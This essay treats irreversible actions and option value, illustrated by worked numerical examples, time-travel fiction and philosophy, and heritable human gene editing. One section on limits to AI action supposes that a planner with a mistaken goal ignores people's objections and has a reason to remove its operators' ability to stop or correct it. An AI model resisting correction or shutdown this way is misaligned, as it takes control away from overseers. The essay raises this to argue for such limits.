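# Irreversible actions and the case for limiting AI: from rewriting the past to launching superintelligence

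## What makes an action irreversible, and what an option is worth

An action is irreversible if nobody can afterwards restore the earlier state, or one as good by some stated standard, at an acceptable cost. Felling an ancient forest is the standard example. It destroys both the forest and the chance to decide differently later, when people may know more about what the forest was worth. In the 1970s economists worked out how to calculate the value of that lost chance. People now use the same reasoning in arguments about editing the genes that parents pass to their children, about software agents that delete files, and about whether and when to build superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work.

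The extreme case is a change to the past, which could remove both the forest and the people who would have missed it. Nobody knows a physical way to do this, and it serves only as a thought experiment. The arguments for limiting AI rest mainly on more ordinary actions, taken from today onward, whose results nobody can undo.

### Degrees of irreversibility

In one sense every action is irreversible, because it will always have happened. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of a man who plays tennis for an afternoon instead of working and can never get that afternoon back. This definition is too broad to help anyone make a decision, because it covers both a game of tennis and the extinction of the tiger.

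It is more useful to ask how much money, time and effort somebody would need to restore the earlier state, which is the action's undo cost. Sunstein suggests that undo costs form a continuum. Owners can often return developed land to its old condition at a price, but sometimes the price is prohibitive, and sometimes the land can't be restored at any price. Irreversibility in the useful sense is the far end of this continuum. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, uses a similar scale that runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion. A change's place on it depends on how long the effects last, what revoking them costs, and how well something else can substitute for what was lost.

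Substitution is the main difficulty in deciding whether an action is reversible, because the answer depends on the standard by which people judge the restored state. A replanted forest may hold the soil and shelter the birds as well as the old one did. Someone who judges by function will then call the felling reversible, while someone who cared about that particular forest will call it irreversible, and neither is mistaken. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) counts a loss as irreparable even when something can be done about it, if the remedy is not enough. He adds that outsiders may never be able to tell whether a remedy is enough.

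Whether a change is irreversible also depends on who has to undo it. A family may be unable to restore its flooded farm even though a national government could do it routinely. The timescale matters too, since a change can be permanent for everyone now alive and still reverse over ten thousand years. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 91 scientific articles that make substantive use of these terms. It found a relative use, tied to a timescale that people care about, and a categorical use, for events such as extinction that nothing can reverse. It also found that 74.7% of the articles gave no definition. A claim that a change is irreversible is therefore incomplete without a timescale and a standard.

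MichaelA (2023) points out in the online essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* that many effects fade on their own once people stop sustaining them. For example, a campaign may get politicians worried about an issue, only for other worries to replace it a year later. A permanent loss can also be small. Losing wisdom teeth is irreversible, but as Sunstein remarks, nobody takes special precautions to keep them.

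### What waiting is worth

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how irreversibility should change an ordinary comparison of the costs and benefits of developing wild land. In their example, the authorities can either keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging. Suppose the authorities cannot yet tell how much the forest will be worth to later generations. If they keep it, they can still log later if hardly anyone turns out to care, but if they log now, they cannot bring the forest back for people who turn out to value it highly. Waiting therefore has a value of its own. Henry (1974) developed the same idea in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*.

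Fisher later listed the conditions for this extra value, in a passage that Sunstein quotes. It exists only if the costs and benefits are uncertain, the uncertainty is expected to shrink over time, and at least one of the alternatives is irreversible.

In an example with invented numbers, acting now gains 10 immediately, then either gains another 60 or loses 60, with equal chances, and nobody can undo the action. Someone who waits gains nothing now but learns which way the action would turn out. They can still act later, without the initial 10, and will do so only if the news is good.

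Acting now: 10 + ½ × 60 − ½ × 60 = 10

Waiting: 0 + ½ × 60 + ½ × 0 = 30

Someone who asked only whether acting has a positive expected value would get 10 and go ahead, giving up the additional 20 they could expect from waiting. The calculation treats a loss of 60 as being as bad as a gain of 60 is good, so fear of risk plays no part in this result. The whole advantage of waiting comes from being able to drop the action if the news is bad.

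The size of the good outcome doesn't affect whether to wait. If it were 600 instead of 60, acting now would be worth 280 and waiting 300. The gap would still be 20, because someone who waits can still get the good outcome. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, derive the general rule for an all-or-nothing development of wild land. Developing at once is worthwhile only if the immediate gain exceeds the loss in the bad case multiplied by its probability. In the example, the immediate gain is 10 and the expected loss is 30, so waiting is better. If the immediate gain were 40, acting now would be better, even if the action were permanent. This fits Arrow and Fisher's account, in which irreversibility lowers the benefits of an action, and the decision-maker then weighs those benefits against the costs as usual.

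Option value is the general term for the value of still being able to choose later. Arrow and Fisher's term, quasi-option value, is narrower. It is the part of the value of waiting that comes from being able to use information that arrives before the choice. In the example it is the full 30, because waiting without any news would be worth nothing. The person would face the same even gamble later and would have missed the 10. Fisher and Hanemann describe quasi-option value as a kind of tax on acting now. If 30 is subtracted from the value of acting, even a person who ignores the coming news, and so values waiting at zero, will make the right choice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a manual on cost-benefit analysis, instead measures it as how much more waiting is worth than the best commitment available today, which is 20 in the example and leads to the same decision.

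The evidence on how large the figure is in real cases is thin. The OECD chapter reports a study of forests in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues, in which uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. It also reports a survey of 158 people about water quality in Clear Lake, Iowa, in which the compensation people implicitly wanted for committing now instead of a year later was more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. The survey was small and the two studies measure different things, so neither gives a figure that applies to other decisions.

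### Three changes to the example

Suppose that somebody can cancel a bad result, once the news is in, at an undo cost of *c*. Acting now then brings in 10, plus 60 in the good case, minus *c* in the bad one:

10 + ½ × 60 − ½ × *c* = 40 − *c*/2

This is more than the 30 from waiting whenever *c* is below 20. If undoing is free, acting now is worth 40, because it also collects the first 10. The same action can therefore be reckless or sensible depending only on its undo cost. Spending money to lower *c*, for instance on backups or exit clauses, can substitute for waiting.

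If the action is again irreversible and waiting forfeits the opportunity with probability *q*, waiting is worth 30 × (1 − *q*). This is more than the 10 from acting now only while *q* is below two thirds. Even with an even chance of losing the opportunity, waiting is worth 15. Still, the risk is real in many decisions. MichaelA observes that delay often reduces the benefits gradually, and that it sometimes misses the only moment at which the action was possible.

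The case for waiting is even weaker if nobody learns anything until somebody acts. Waiting then only postpones the same gamble, so it is worth 0, while acting now is worth 10. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning, in contrast with independent learning, where the information does not depend on the development itself. The two can also be called learning by doing and learning by waiting. Their example of learning by doing is oil off the coast of California, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell commercially. They thought such cases were not typical of environmental decisions, because a government can usually get the information it most needs without development. Biologists, for example, can study the medicinal properties of plants without clearing the land they grow on. The name "learning by waiting" is slightly misleading,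 since somebody still has to pay for the research and carry it out.

Even where only action teaches anything, acting in full may be unnecessary. Much depends, as Fisher and Hanemann stress, on how much development it takes to produce the information. Suppose that building on a fraction *f* of the land reveals the truth about all of it, and that gains and losses scale with the area. The trial brings in 10*f* at once and costs 60*f* in the bad case, while the rest of the land stays open to a later decision:

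10*f* + ½ × 60 − ½ × 60*f* = 30 − 20*f*

A trial on one hundredth of the land is worth 29.8, almost as much as free news. A trial on all of it is the original action, worth 10. The high value of a small trial depends on its being a fair sample of the full action, and for some actions it will not be. Where it is, the trial becomes a third choice beside acting and waiting. Tewari (2026), who works at an investment company, treats it this way in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a model of firms adopting AI.

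### Where irreversibility does not favour waiting

According to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing if the ignorance will never be resolved. It also gains nothing if the decision would be the same whatever the news. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, shows this in a model of a planner who can pave farmland for highways but cannot turn highways back into farms. The prospect of better information makes the planner pave less today, but only if some of the possible news would lead to more paving later and some would not.

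Epstein proves that if waiting is already the right choice in an all-or-nothing decision, the prospect of better information never overturns it. This result does not always hold when the choice is a matter of degree. His counterexample is a person living off savings who expects to get better information about investment returns. Because spending is irreversible, that prospect gives the person a reason to save more now and have more to invest when the information comes. But better information also leads to better investments, so the person can expect to be richer and can spend more today. Which effect is larger depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how fast the value of an extra unit of money falls as a person gets richer. If it is below 1, the person saves more. If it is above 1, the person saves less, and at exactly 1 the prospect of information changes nothing.

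Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) reached a related result for a good whose use may do damage later, such as fuels that release greenhouse gases. The expectation of scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if "prudence" is more than twice absolute risk aversion. Prudence here means the strength of the motive to set more aside when the future becomes riskier. With the kind of preferences in Epstein's savings model, the condition is that relative risk aversion is below 1, the same threshold as Epstein's. Gollier and colleagues call the conditions quite restrictive but plausible. In *The Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher conclude that the prospect of learning favours flexibility in more cases than economists generally recognise. The published version, *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* (2007),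 adds that the effect fails when people are unwilling to trade benefits at one date for benefits at another.

These results apply to choices about how much of something to do today. They don't cover all-or-nothing choices, so they weaken the argument for delaying a single decision to launch less than they weaken the argument for going slowly on emissions or spending.

Waiting can also be irreversible, and this objection applies to every case. Climate policy is the standard example. Waiting lets gases build up that will stay in the air for centuries, but a government that acts spends money on equipment and cannot recover it if warming turns out mild. In models that Kolstad and, separately, Ulph and Ulph published in the 1990s, the irreversibility is a limit on a planner's choices, because a planner who finds that past emissions were too high cannot make up for them at once. Sunstein goes further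 and argues that such problems involve "irreversibilities, not irreversibility", since a precaution against one permanent harm may cause another, as when a country cuts its use of coal by building nuclear plants.

In the example, suppose waiting causes a permanent loss of *L*. Waiting is then worth 30 − *L*, and acting is better once *L* exceeds 20. The theory doesn't determine which side has the larger permanent loss. Warming and the spending to prevent it are both irreversible, so irreversibility alone can't decide between them. Sunstein favors cutting emissions because he judges that the lasting losses from warming outweigh the sunk costs of preventing it.

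### Whether a maximising machine ignores option value

Theorists often model an AI agent as a maximiser of expected value. For each action, the agent multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then takes the action with the highest total. Li (2026) argues in *Metis AI* that because this method treats a decision as a one-shot calculation, it will systematically underweight quasi-option value, and machines built on it will commit too early.

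Li's charge is wrong as a claim about expected value in general. It holds against a system that compares single steps in isolation, but not against one that models its own later learning. The 30 for waiting in the example is itself an expected value. A planner that looks ahead gets it by working out the best action for each piece of news that might arrive, then averaging over the news. A cruder planner averages the outcomes before choosing, so it puts the later gamble at zero, puts waiting at zero, and acts. Fisher and Hanemann call this a common error among human analysts, who replace uncertain quantities with their averages too soon. They agree with their critic A. Myrick Freeman that a properly structured analysis needs no separate entry for quasi-option value. The decision-maker in Epstein's models is also an ordinary maximiser of expected utility, who takes future information into account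 from the start.

This is only partly reassuring, because the calculation is only as good as the probabilities in it. Let *p* be the planner's probability that the action will turn out well. Acting now is worth 120*p* − 50 and waiting is worth 60*p*, so the planner acts now if *p* exceeds five sixths. A planner that puts the chance at 90% when it is really 50% will therefore act at once and lose 20 in expected value compared with waiting, even though it calculated the option value correctly from its own probabilities. At complete certainty, quasi-option value is zero because the planner expects to learn nothing by waiting.

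Certainty about the goal is worse than overconfidence about the facts. Suppose the result is good if people want it and bad if they don't, but the planner's objective gives it +60 either way. Waiting would reveal that people hate the result, but that news wouldn't change the planner's calculation, so the planner concludes that waiting loses 10 and gains nothing. The same planner may be excellent at valuing information about means, and may wait to learn which route to its goal is shortest. It protects the options that serve its own objective, and other people's options only when they coincide with those. One remedy is to leave the planner uncertain about the goal and have it treat people's reactions as evidence. Another is to subtract a penalty from its reward when it closes off options.

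### Three limits whose absence makes AI action unbounded

AI action is unbounded when nothing effectively limits the system's goals, what it may affect, or its freedom from being stopped. People often use words like "autonomous" or "powerful" without distinguishing these three kinds of freedom, but a system can have any two without the third.

The limit on the objective concerns when to stop. A system can fully meet a bounded objective, after which further action gains nothing. For example, a system asked to reserve a table for four is finished when it has the table. With an unbounded objective, such as making as much money as possible, more is always better, so no outcome is good enough to stop at. The system could still find a use for anything it hasn't touched, such as a forest or a reserve fund. It is easy to make a bounded task open-ended by accident. If the reservation system maximises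 its probability of having the table, it can always gain a little more by checking again or booking a second restaurant as a backup.

The limit on scope restricts which files, accounts, machines and people a system's actions can affect. A program with access to one folder can at worst ruin that folder, whatever its objective. In the example, this limit caps the loss in the bad case, which lowers the immediate gain needed to justify acting at once.

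The remaining limit is that operators must be able to stop the system. A system is corrigible if it lets its operators correct it or shut it down and does not act to prevent this. Stopping a system does not bring back what it has already destroyed, but it saves whatever the system has not yet reached, so a long course of action is much easier to undo if it is stopped partway. This limit is also the one that the planner with a mistaken goal has a reason to remove. By its own calculation, a correction can only lower its score, so the operators' ability to make one is a disadvantage.

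Each limit can partly substitute for the others. A trading program built to maximize profit without limit is tolerable while it has a fixed sum to trade with and a person can switch it off. Without the cap on money, safety depends on the switch working and on someone reaching it before the trades have gone through.

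## Rewriting the past so that humans evolve differently

A project to improve human evolution by changing the past would have none of the three limits just described. Its goal would have no natural stopping point, its effects would reach everyone born afterwards, and none of those people could stop it.

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem imagined such a project in "The Twentieth Voyage", a comic story from 1971. The space traveller Ijon Tichy is visited by his older self, who after a few attempts persuades him to go to the 27th century and run a computer-aided programme for repairing history. The staff intend to tidy up everything from the formation of the solar system onwards, on humane and rational principles. Every job goes wrong and produces something familiar, such as the tilt of the Earth's axis, the craters on the Moon, the ice ages or the end of the dinosaurs, so the staff cause the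 defects they set out to repair. One employee ends up in prehistory and fathers the Neanderthals. In *Podróż dwudziesta*, an entry in a catalogue of time-travel fiction, Main classes the story as having a single consistent timeline, because whatever the project attempts results in what was already there.

In Isaac Asimov's novel *The End of Eternity* (1955), officials of an organisation called Eternity live outside ordinary time and successfully edit history, looking for the smallest change that will produce the result they want. They put reducing suffering first, so much technology and art never comes to exist. A technician named Harlan falls in love with a woman and hides her outside time, because a planned change would affect her century and he wants her to stay as she is. She turns out to come from the far future, where people know the harm the edits have done. Each edit makes life safer,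 but together they remove humanity's chance to settle the galaxy, which the officials never valued. In every history that contains Eternity, humans put safety first and reach the stars so late that other species have already taken the galaxy. Harlan lets her prevent Eternity's founding.

In Orson Scott Card's *Pastwatch* (1996), researchers who watch the past through machines discover that they can also change it, and that somebody already has. In an earlier history, Columbus led a crusade to the east that exhausted Europe, and a Central American empire that practised human sacrifice conquered the world. People from that history sent Columbus a vision that turned him west, which led to the European conquest of the Americas. The researchers' own world is close to ecological collapse, so they decide to erase it in turn. Three of them travel back, spread immunity to European diseases and strand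 Columbus in the Caribbean, and the peoples of Europe and the Americas later meet as equals.

### One consistent history

Lem's story fits the account of time travel that most philosophers accept. In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, Lewis (1976) argues that travel to the past is possible provided there is only one past. He separates external time, which is time itself, from personal time, which is roughly what the traveller's wristwatch measures. Someone who travels back arrives later by the watch and earlier by the calendar, but the year of arrival does not happen twice. Lewis compares this to a railway line that crosses itself on a trestle, so that a passenger passes the same trestle at mile five and again at mile seven.

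Lewis's example is Tim, who hates his grandfather, travels back to 1920 and lies in wait the following year to shoot him. Tim has a good rifle, long practice and a clear line of fire, so by any ordinary standard he can kill Grandfather. Yet he can't, because Grandfather died in bed in 1957. Lewis replies that both statements are true. Something can happen if it is compatible with certain facts, and the two statements rely on different sets of facts. Tim will fail for some commonplace reason, such as a distracting noise or a loss of nerve.

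Smith (2026), in *On Lewis's Way Out*, thinks nobody needs to explain what stops a time traveller from crushing a leaf that nobody crushed. Asking for an explanation is like asking Smith why he didn't put his shoes both in the cupboard and not in the cupboard. Neither description fits a possible event, so there is nothing to prevent. The puzzle doesn't depend on free will. Smith quotes a version by the philosopher John Earman in which a rocket is programmed to fire a probe into the past unless it has already detected the probe's return. The rocket would then fire the probe if and only if it did not fire it, which is impossible.

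Physicists have studied the same problem with billiard balls. Igor Novikov and others proposed around 1990 that only events consistent with the whole of history can happen. Suppose a ball falls into a wormhole, comes out earlier and knocks its younger self off course, so that it never falls in. Echeverria, Klinkhammer and Thorne (1991) found that the same starting conditions also allow consistent outcomes. In these, the older ball only grazes the younger one, which still enters the wormhole, but on a slightly altered path that causes it to come out and deliver the same glancing blow. For some starting conditions they found infinitely many such outcomes, so the laws of motion did not determine which would occur.

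If there is one consistent history, nobody can change anything that has happened. Travellers can still affect the past, in the sense that it would have been different without them. They might rescue a sailor whom historians list as missing, if she in fact lived on elsewhere, but they could not save anyone who drowned. A project to redesign human evolution could at most be one of the causes of the evolution that took place. If its staff tried to produce a different outcome, a remarkable run of mishaps would have to stop them all. The philosopher Paul Horwich objected to time travel in general because such coincidences are extremely improbable. Smith has argued that the problem can be solved.

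### An overwritten history

Asimov and Card need something stronger. For a traveller to erase an event, it must first be true that the event happened and later be true that it never did. The standard logic of tenses rules this out. It contains the theorem

φ → GPφ

where P means "it has at some time been the case that" and G means "it will always be the case that". Whatever is the case now will always have been the case.

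Several philosophers get round this by adding a second dimension of time. *The Logic of Past-Alteration* explains their idea with a rewritable disc, an analogy adapted from the philosopher G. C. Goddu. Someone plays a film, rewinds it and records a television programme over the first ten minutes. Minute five of the disc now holds something different from what it held half an hour ago by the clock on the wall. When history is overwritten, the second dimension corresponds to the wall clock, and the year 1955 can contain different events at different points in that dimension. Lewis cites the opening chapters of *The End of Eternity* as an account of such two-dimensional time, although he thinks the ending requires some other conception.

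*The Logic of Past-Alteration* objects that this gives a change along the extra dimension and not a change in ordinary time. It argues that one dimension is enough if time has an unusual structure. Normally, if one moment lies in the future of another, the other lies in its past. The paper drops this rule. Its example is the film *Back to the Future*, in which terrorists shoot the inventor Doc Brown in 1985 and his friend Marty escapes in a time machine to 1955, where he warns him. The moments after Marty's departure lie in the future of the shooting, but the shooting does not lie in their past. A different 1955 does, one that includes Marty. Just before he leaves, the following is then true:

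q ∧ FH¬q

Here *q* means that Doc's body is full of bullets, F means "it will be the case that" and H means "it has always been the case that". Doc is full of bullets, and it will be the case that he never was. This is a contradiction in standard tense logic but not in the paper's weaker logic. The paper leaves open whether time could really have such a structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Time Travel* describe a related proposal by Peter Vranas, who holds that someone could replace the past but not transform it.

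If history can be overwritten, a time traveller can alter the past and erase people and events. Whether these are lost completely depends on one's view of time. If all times are equally real, they still exist in some part of reality, although nobody in the new history can reach them. If reality changes as time passes, they may be gone entirely, in which case it is true that they never existed or happened.

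### A branching history

Lewis also considers what would happen if time branched. In one branch, Grandfather lives, Tim is born, and Tim eventually disappears in his time machine. In the other, Tim arrives in 1920 and kills Grandfather, who leaves no descendants, so Tim is never born in that branch. The story is consistent, but Tim hasn't changed the past, because both branches exist and Grandfather lives in one of them.

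The physicist David Deutsch gave a quantum version in 1991. In a simplified form, let *p* be the probability that a killer steps out of the time machine in 1920. If he does, Grandfather dies and no grandson sets out. If he doesn't, the grandson is born and sets out, which has probability 1 − *p*. The person who steps out has to be the person who set out, so the two probabilities must match:

*p* = 1 − *p*, and therefore *p* = ½

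A quantum mixture of yes and no can satisfy this equation, though neither answer alone can. Deutsch interprets the mixture as many universes, so the killer leaves one where Grandfather lived and arrives in another where Grandfather dies.

A traveller in branching time can create a better history but does not remove the worse one. Every plague and massacre in the original branch still happened to the people there. *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (Wasserman, 2026), a review that shares its title with Lewis's paper from fifty years earlier, reports that Lewis did not count jumps between parallel histories as the time travel found in stories, because the traveller does not reach the past in which he previously existed. By the standard used for the felled forest, creating a better branch would be like planting a second forest in another country, which may be well worth doing but does not restore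 the first.

### What physics allows

General relativity is compatible with journeys into the past. In 1949 Kurt Gödel described universes in which a rocket on a sufficiently wide curve could reach any region of the past and return. Physicists call such looping paths closed timelike curves. In *Time Machines*, Earman, Wüthrich and Manchak report a growing consensus among philosophers that the grandfather paradox does not rule out these curves. They add that physicists have been studying whether general relativity would let anyone operate a machine that produces one.

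There are strong reasons to doubt that backward time travel is possible. Gödel's universes rotate, and astronomers have found no sign that ours does. Wormhole designs need more negative energy than anyone knows how to obtain. Stephen Hawking conjectured in 1992 that backward time travel is physically impossible, and nobody has yet proved the conjecture or found a method of time travel that would disprove it.

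Prehistory is even harder to reach, because a traveller using a wormhole time machine could go back only to the date when the machine began to work. A machine switched on tomorrow could not reach the Pleistocene, when modern humans evolved, unless a natural loop already went back that far. Asimov's officials face a similar limit, since their ordinary vehicles cannot enter the centuries before Eternity began. Travel into the future is established physics, but it does not alter the past. In Wasserman's example, Bob flies away from Earth at near the speed of light and comes back younger than his twin sister Alice, who stayed at home.

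Relativity also does not support overwriting the past. Each solution of its equations describes the complete history of a universe, so there is no earlier version for a traveller to replace. Deutsch's proposal supports branching, and no established physical theory describes a past that happened one way and was then changed.

Writers on AI risk almost never draw on literal time travel. The nearest case is Eliezer Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump, an imaginary machine that grants wishes by resetting time, which he uses to illustrate how hard it is to state a wish. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1991 about computers that would send results back in time to themselves, but he was interested in computing power and did not argue for limits on AI.

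### Why a time machine is a poor undo button

If overwriting the past were possible, a time machine would seem to make every action reversible. In the earlier numerical example, acting at once is worth 40 if anyone can cancel a bad result without loss, while waiting is worth 30. With a time machine, nobody would have a reason to wait before doing anything.

Undoing a change requires someone who wants the old state back, a record of it, and a machine that still works. A change deep in prehistory could remove all three.

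The people most likely to object to rewriting the past are those it would erase. They can object only until the time traveller leaves. After that, they will never have existed, and the people who exist instead will have no reason to miss them.

Changing the past also erases the archives of the old history. The traveller may remember that history, but *The Logic of Past-Alteration* points out that nothing in the new one explains her memories. As far as anyone can tell, she appeared from nowhere with memories of things that never happened, and sensible people would conclude that she was deluded. Novelists have to invent ways round this. Asimov puts his officials outside time, and Card has a traveller carry a message on metal plates inside his skull, where archaeologists find it centuries later.

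Without a record of the original history, nobody can compare it with the new one to learn whether the change was an improvement. A small trial doesn't help either. Building on one hundredth of a piece of land leaves the rest as it was, but moving one band of hunters to another valley 100,000 years ago may alter the later world as much as any larger intervention.

The machine may vanish too, since differently evolved humans might never build one. The science fiction writer Larry Niven argued more generally in a 1971 essay that if people can change the past, they will keep changing it until they happen to produce a history in which nobody invents a time machine. *The End of Eternity* concludes this way. The changes stop only when nobody can undo the last one, and nothing guarantees that the resulting history is good.

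### Whom a changed past would wrong

Derek Parfit observed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a person's existence depends on accidents of timing. If your parents had conceived a child a month later, a different egg and sperm would have met and the child would have been someone else. Parfit asked how many people could claim that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

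A change in deep prehistory has far longer to spread. Rohde, Olson and Chang (2004) modelled human ancestry and estimated that, as recently as several thousand years ago, everyone alive was an ancestor of either all present-day humans or none. If they are right, a traveller who prevented the birth of someone born 50,000 years ago who has descendants alive today would remove an ancestor of everybody on Earth.

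This raises what Parfit called the non-identity problem. People usually say that an action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. But the people in the new history would not otherwise have existed. If their lives are worth living, they can't complain that the traveller made them worse off, even if their lives are much harder than those of the people they replaced.

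The people in the old history have a better complaint. In Parfit's cases, the people who never come to exist because of a decision are merely possible people. But when a traveller overwrites history, some eight billion actual people are alive, and the change will end their plans and attachments. They lose everything they had, even if they feel no pain and leave no one to mourn them. We have good reason to think this wrongs them, even though after the change they will never have existed. Otherwise, a murderer could clear himself by also erasing his victim's birth.

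The complaint holds only if changing the past overwrites the original history. If the change creates a new branch instead, the original population carries on, and the moral question is whether to create a second one. The traveller also replaces nobody if there is a single, consistent history.

The case for intervening rests on how much suffering the past contains. In the historical societies that Volk and Atkinson (2013) surveyed, about a quarter of infants died in their first year and nearly half of all children died before adulthood. A slightly hardier or gentler human species might have been spared a great deal of suffering. Someone who cares how well lives go, regardless of who lives them, can also set aside the non-identity problem. Parfit held that of two outcomes with the same number of people, the one where people are worse off is worse, even if they are different people. But he never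 found a principle that satisfied him for outcomes with different numbers of people, and changing human evolution would almost certainly change the number.

The project is harder to justify as a rescue of history's victims. Card's travellers arrive before Columbus does, so the people already living in the Caribbean escape what was coming. But anyone conceived much later is a different person from those who would otherwise have lived, so an early intervention mostly replaces people instead of rescuing them. Changing human evolution 100,000 years ago would mean that the people who were enslaved never lived at all, including the many who found their lives worth living despite slavery. Someone acting for the victims' sake should choose the latest date that would still prevent the harm, which is far too late to redesign the species.

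Robert Adams pointed out in 1979 that people alive today owe their existence to past evils, so wishing those evils away would mean wishing themselves away. This explains why people might be reluctant to change the past, but it doesn't show that they would be right, since those who benefit from a crime are poor judges of whether it should have happened. The humans who evolved instead would be no more impartial, because they would probably be attached to their own history and would judge it by values that their evolution had shaped.

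### Predicting a different evolution

The case for intervening also assumes that the traveller can choose what humans become. Biologists disagree about how far evolution would repeat itself. Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Wonderful Life* (1989) that replaying the history of life from an early point would probably not produce anything like humans. Simon Conway Morris replied in *Life's Solution* (2003) that evolution repeatedly produces the same designs, such as the camera-like eyes of both octopuses and vertebrates, and that humanlike intelligence was to be expected.

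On a small scale, biologists can replay evolution. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same strain, and his laboratory has frozen samples at intervals ever since. All twelve populations evolved faster growth and larger cells. Only one, after about 31,500 generations, evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) then restarted that population from frozen samples of different ages. Trillions of cells from the ancestor and the first 15,000 generations failed to evolve the ability again, while later samples sometimes did. They concluded that an earlier mutation, present by about generation 20,000, had made the ability easier to evolve.

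Someone who examined the population at generation 10,000 might therefore have predicted the larger cells, but probably not the new diet. At 25 years a generation, 31,500 human generations come to almost 800,000 years, and humans, unlike the bacteria in the flasks, evolved with culture and a changing climate. Unlike a traveller who overwrites the past, Lenski's laboratory keeps the old population in a freezer while the replay runs in another flask, so the researchers can compare the two and throw the replay away.

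Errors also accumulate over a long chain of events. If a plan needs 500 steps and each independently has a 99% chance of going as intended, the chance that all of them do is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation underestimates the chance of success where natural selection leads different starting points to the same result, as it did with cell size. It fits better when a plan depends on particular mutations arriving in a particular order, as the citrate result did. Nobody knows which kind of plan would make humans less violent.

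Rewriting the past would certainly eliminate everyone now alive, even though a defender of the project could argue that an unpredictable change might just as easily improve the world as spoil it. In some of the possible replacement histories, no species ever develops medicine or moral concern for strangers. Our history did produce such a species, but this is no evidence that most histories would, because nobody could have asked the question in one that didn't.

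## Heritable gene editing: altering human evolution from now on

Several laboratories can edit the DNA of a human embryo. If the embryo becomes a person, that person's descendants may inherit the change. Eggs, sperm and early embryos belong to the germline, the cells that pass DNA to the next generation. Ordinary gene therapy does not change the germline. As Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) explains, a doctor who treats haemophilia with gene therapy changes cells in one patient's body, and the patient's children do not inherit the change.

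Opponents of germline editing have long feared that a mistake could create a new disease and make it permanent in the species. The geneticist Eric Lander, quoted in KEDT's *Scientific Panel Says Editing Heritable Human Genes Could Be OK In The Future* (2017), called for extraordinary caution with technologies that could leave "a permanent mark on the human population". How long such a mark would last depends mostly on how many people carry the edit and how it spreads.

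### The first edited children

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos that his team had edited. The team used CRISPR-Cas9, a tool in which a short guide molecule leads a cutting protein to a chosen place in the DNA. They targeted *CCR5*, the gene for a receptor that most strains of HIV use to enter white blood cells. The twins' father had HIV and their mother did not, and He Jiankui wanted the children to be immune.

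Wang and Yang (2019), in *Gene-edited babies*, reviewed the slides He Jiankui presented, since he had not published the data. They thought the edit was unnecessary, because fertility clinics can already keep a father from passing on HIV and most people can avoid catching it later. Some Europeans carry a natural variant of *CCR5* that protects against HIV, though even people with two copies can catch certain strains. The twins did not get this variant. When Cas9 cuts DNA, the cell rejoins the ends and often adds or loses a few letters. According to *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection*, Nana has one extra letter in one copy of the gene and four missing from the other, which probably disables both. Her twin, Lulu, has 15 letters missing from one copy, with an unknown effect, and an ordinary second copy, so she can probably catch HIV. Mice without the gene are more vulnerable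 to several other viruses.

Of the 19 edited embryos the team tested, 12 still contained unedited copies of the gene. Finding only edited copies would have proved little, because the team could sample only a few cells from each embryo and the rest might have had different DNA, a condition called mosaicism. Testing every cell destroys the embryo, and Wits University still describes this as a major unresolved obstacle. The samples from the newborn twins came from cord blood, the umbilical cord and the placenta, so they do not show what the girls' eggs carry or whether the edits are heritable.

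In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted He Jiankui of illegal medical practice and sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* reports that one co-defendant was sentenced to two years and the other to 18 months with probation. The verdict mentioned a third edited child. After his release, He Jiankui told an interviewer that the twins were healthy, but he would not answer more detailed questions, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Gene editing embryos* (2025).

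### Moratoria, laws and companies

Ethicists and lawyers had debated such edits since 1972, decades before anyone could make them, according to *Human germline editing in the era of CRISPR-Cas*. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* recounts that the organising committee of a 2015 international summit opposed any clinical use until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was a consensus in favour. Two years later the US National Academies concluded that trials might one day be permissible for serious diseases. He Jiankui went ahead with clinical use although the safety problems were unresolved and there was no consensus. In March 2019 Lander and 17 colleagues responded in *Nature* by calling for a global moratorium. They wanted each government to forbid clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years, and then decide for itself,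 with public notice and debate.

No treaty followed, and *Technology-responsive regulation for genome editing* describes international governance as mainly "soft law", meaning summit statements and expert guidance that bind nobody unless governments adopt them. National law is stricter. Katie Hunt of CNN (2026), in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, counts 70 countries with laws against germline editing, and Wits University finds no country whose law explicitly permits it. China has since made it a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison. In the United States, Congress bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for it. South Africa's research ethics council withdrew a disputed section on the subject from its guidelines in 2025, and a national meeting in October 2026 did not decide whether to allow it.

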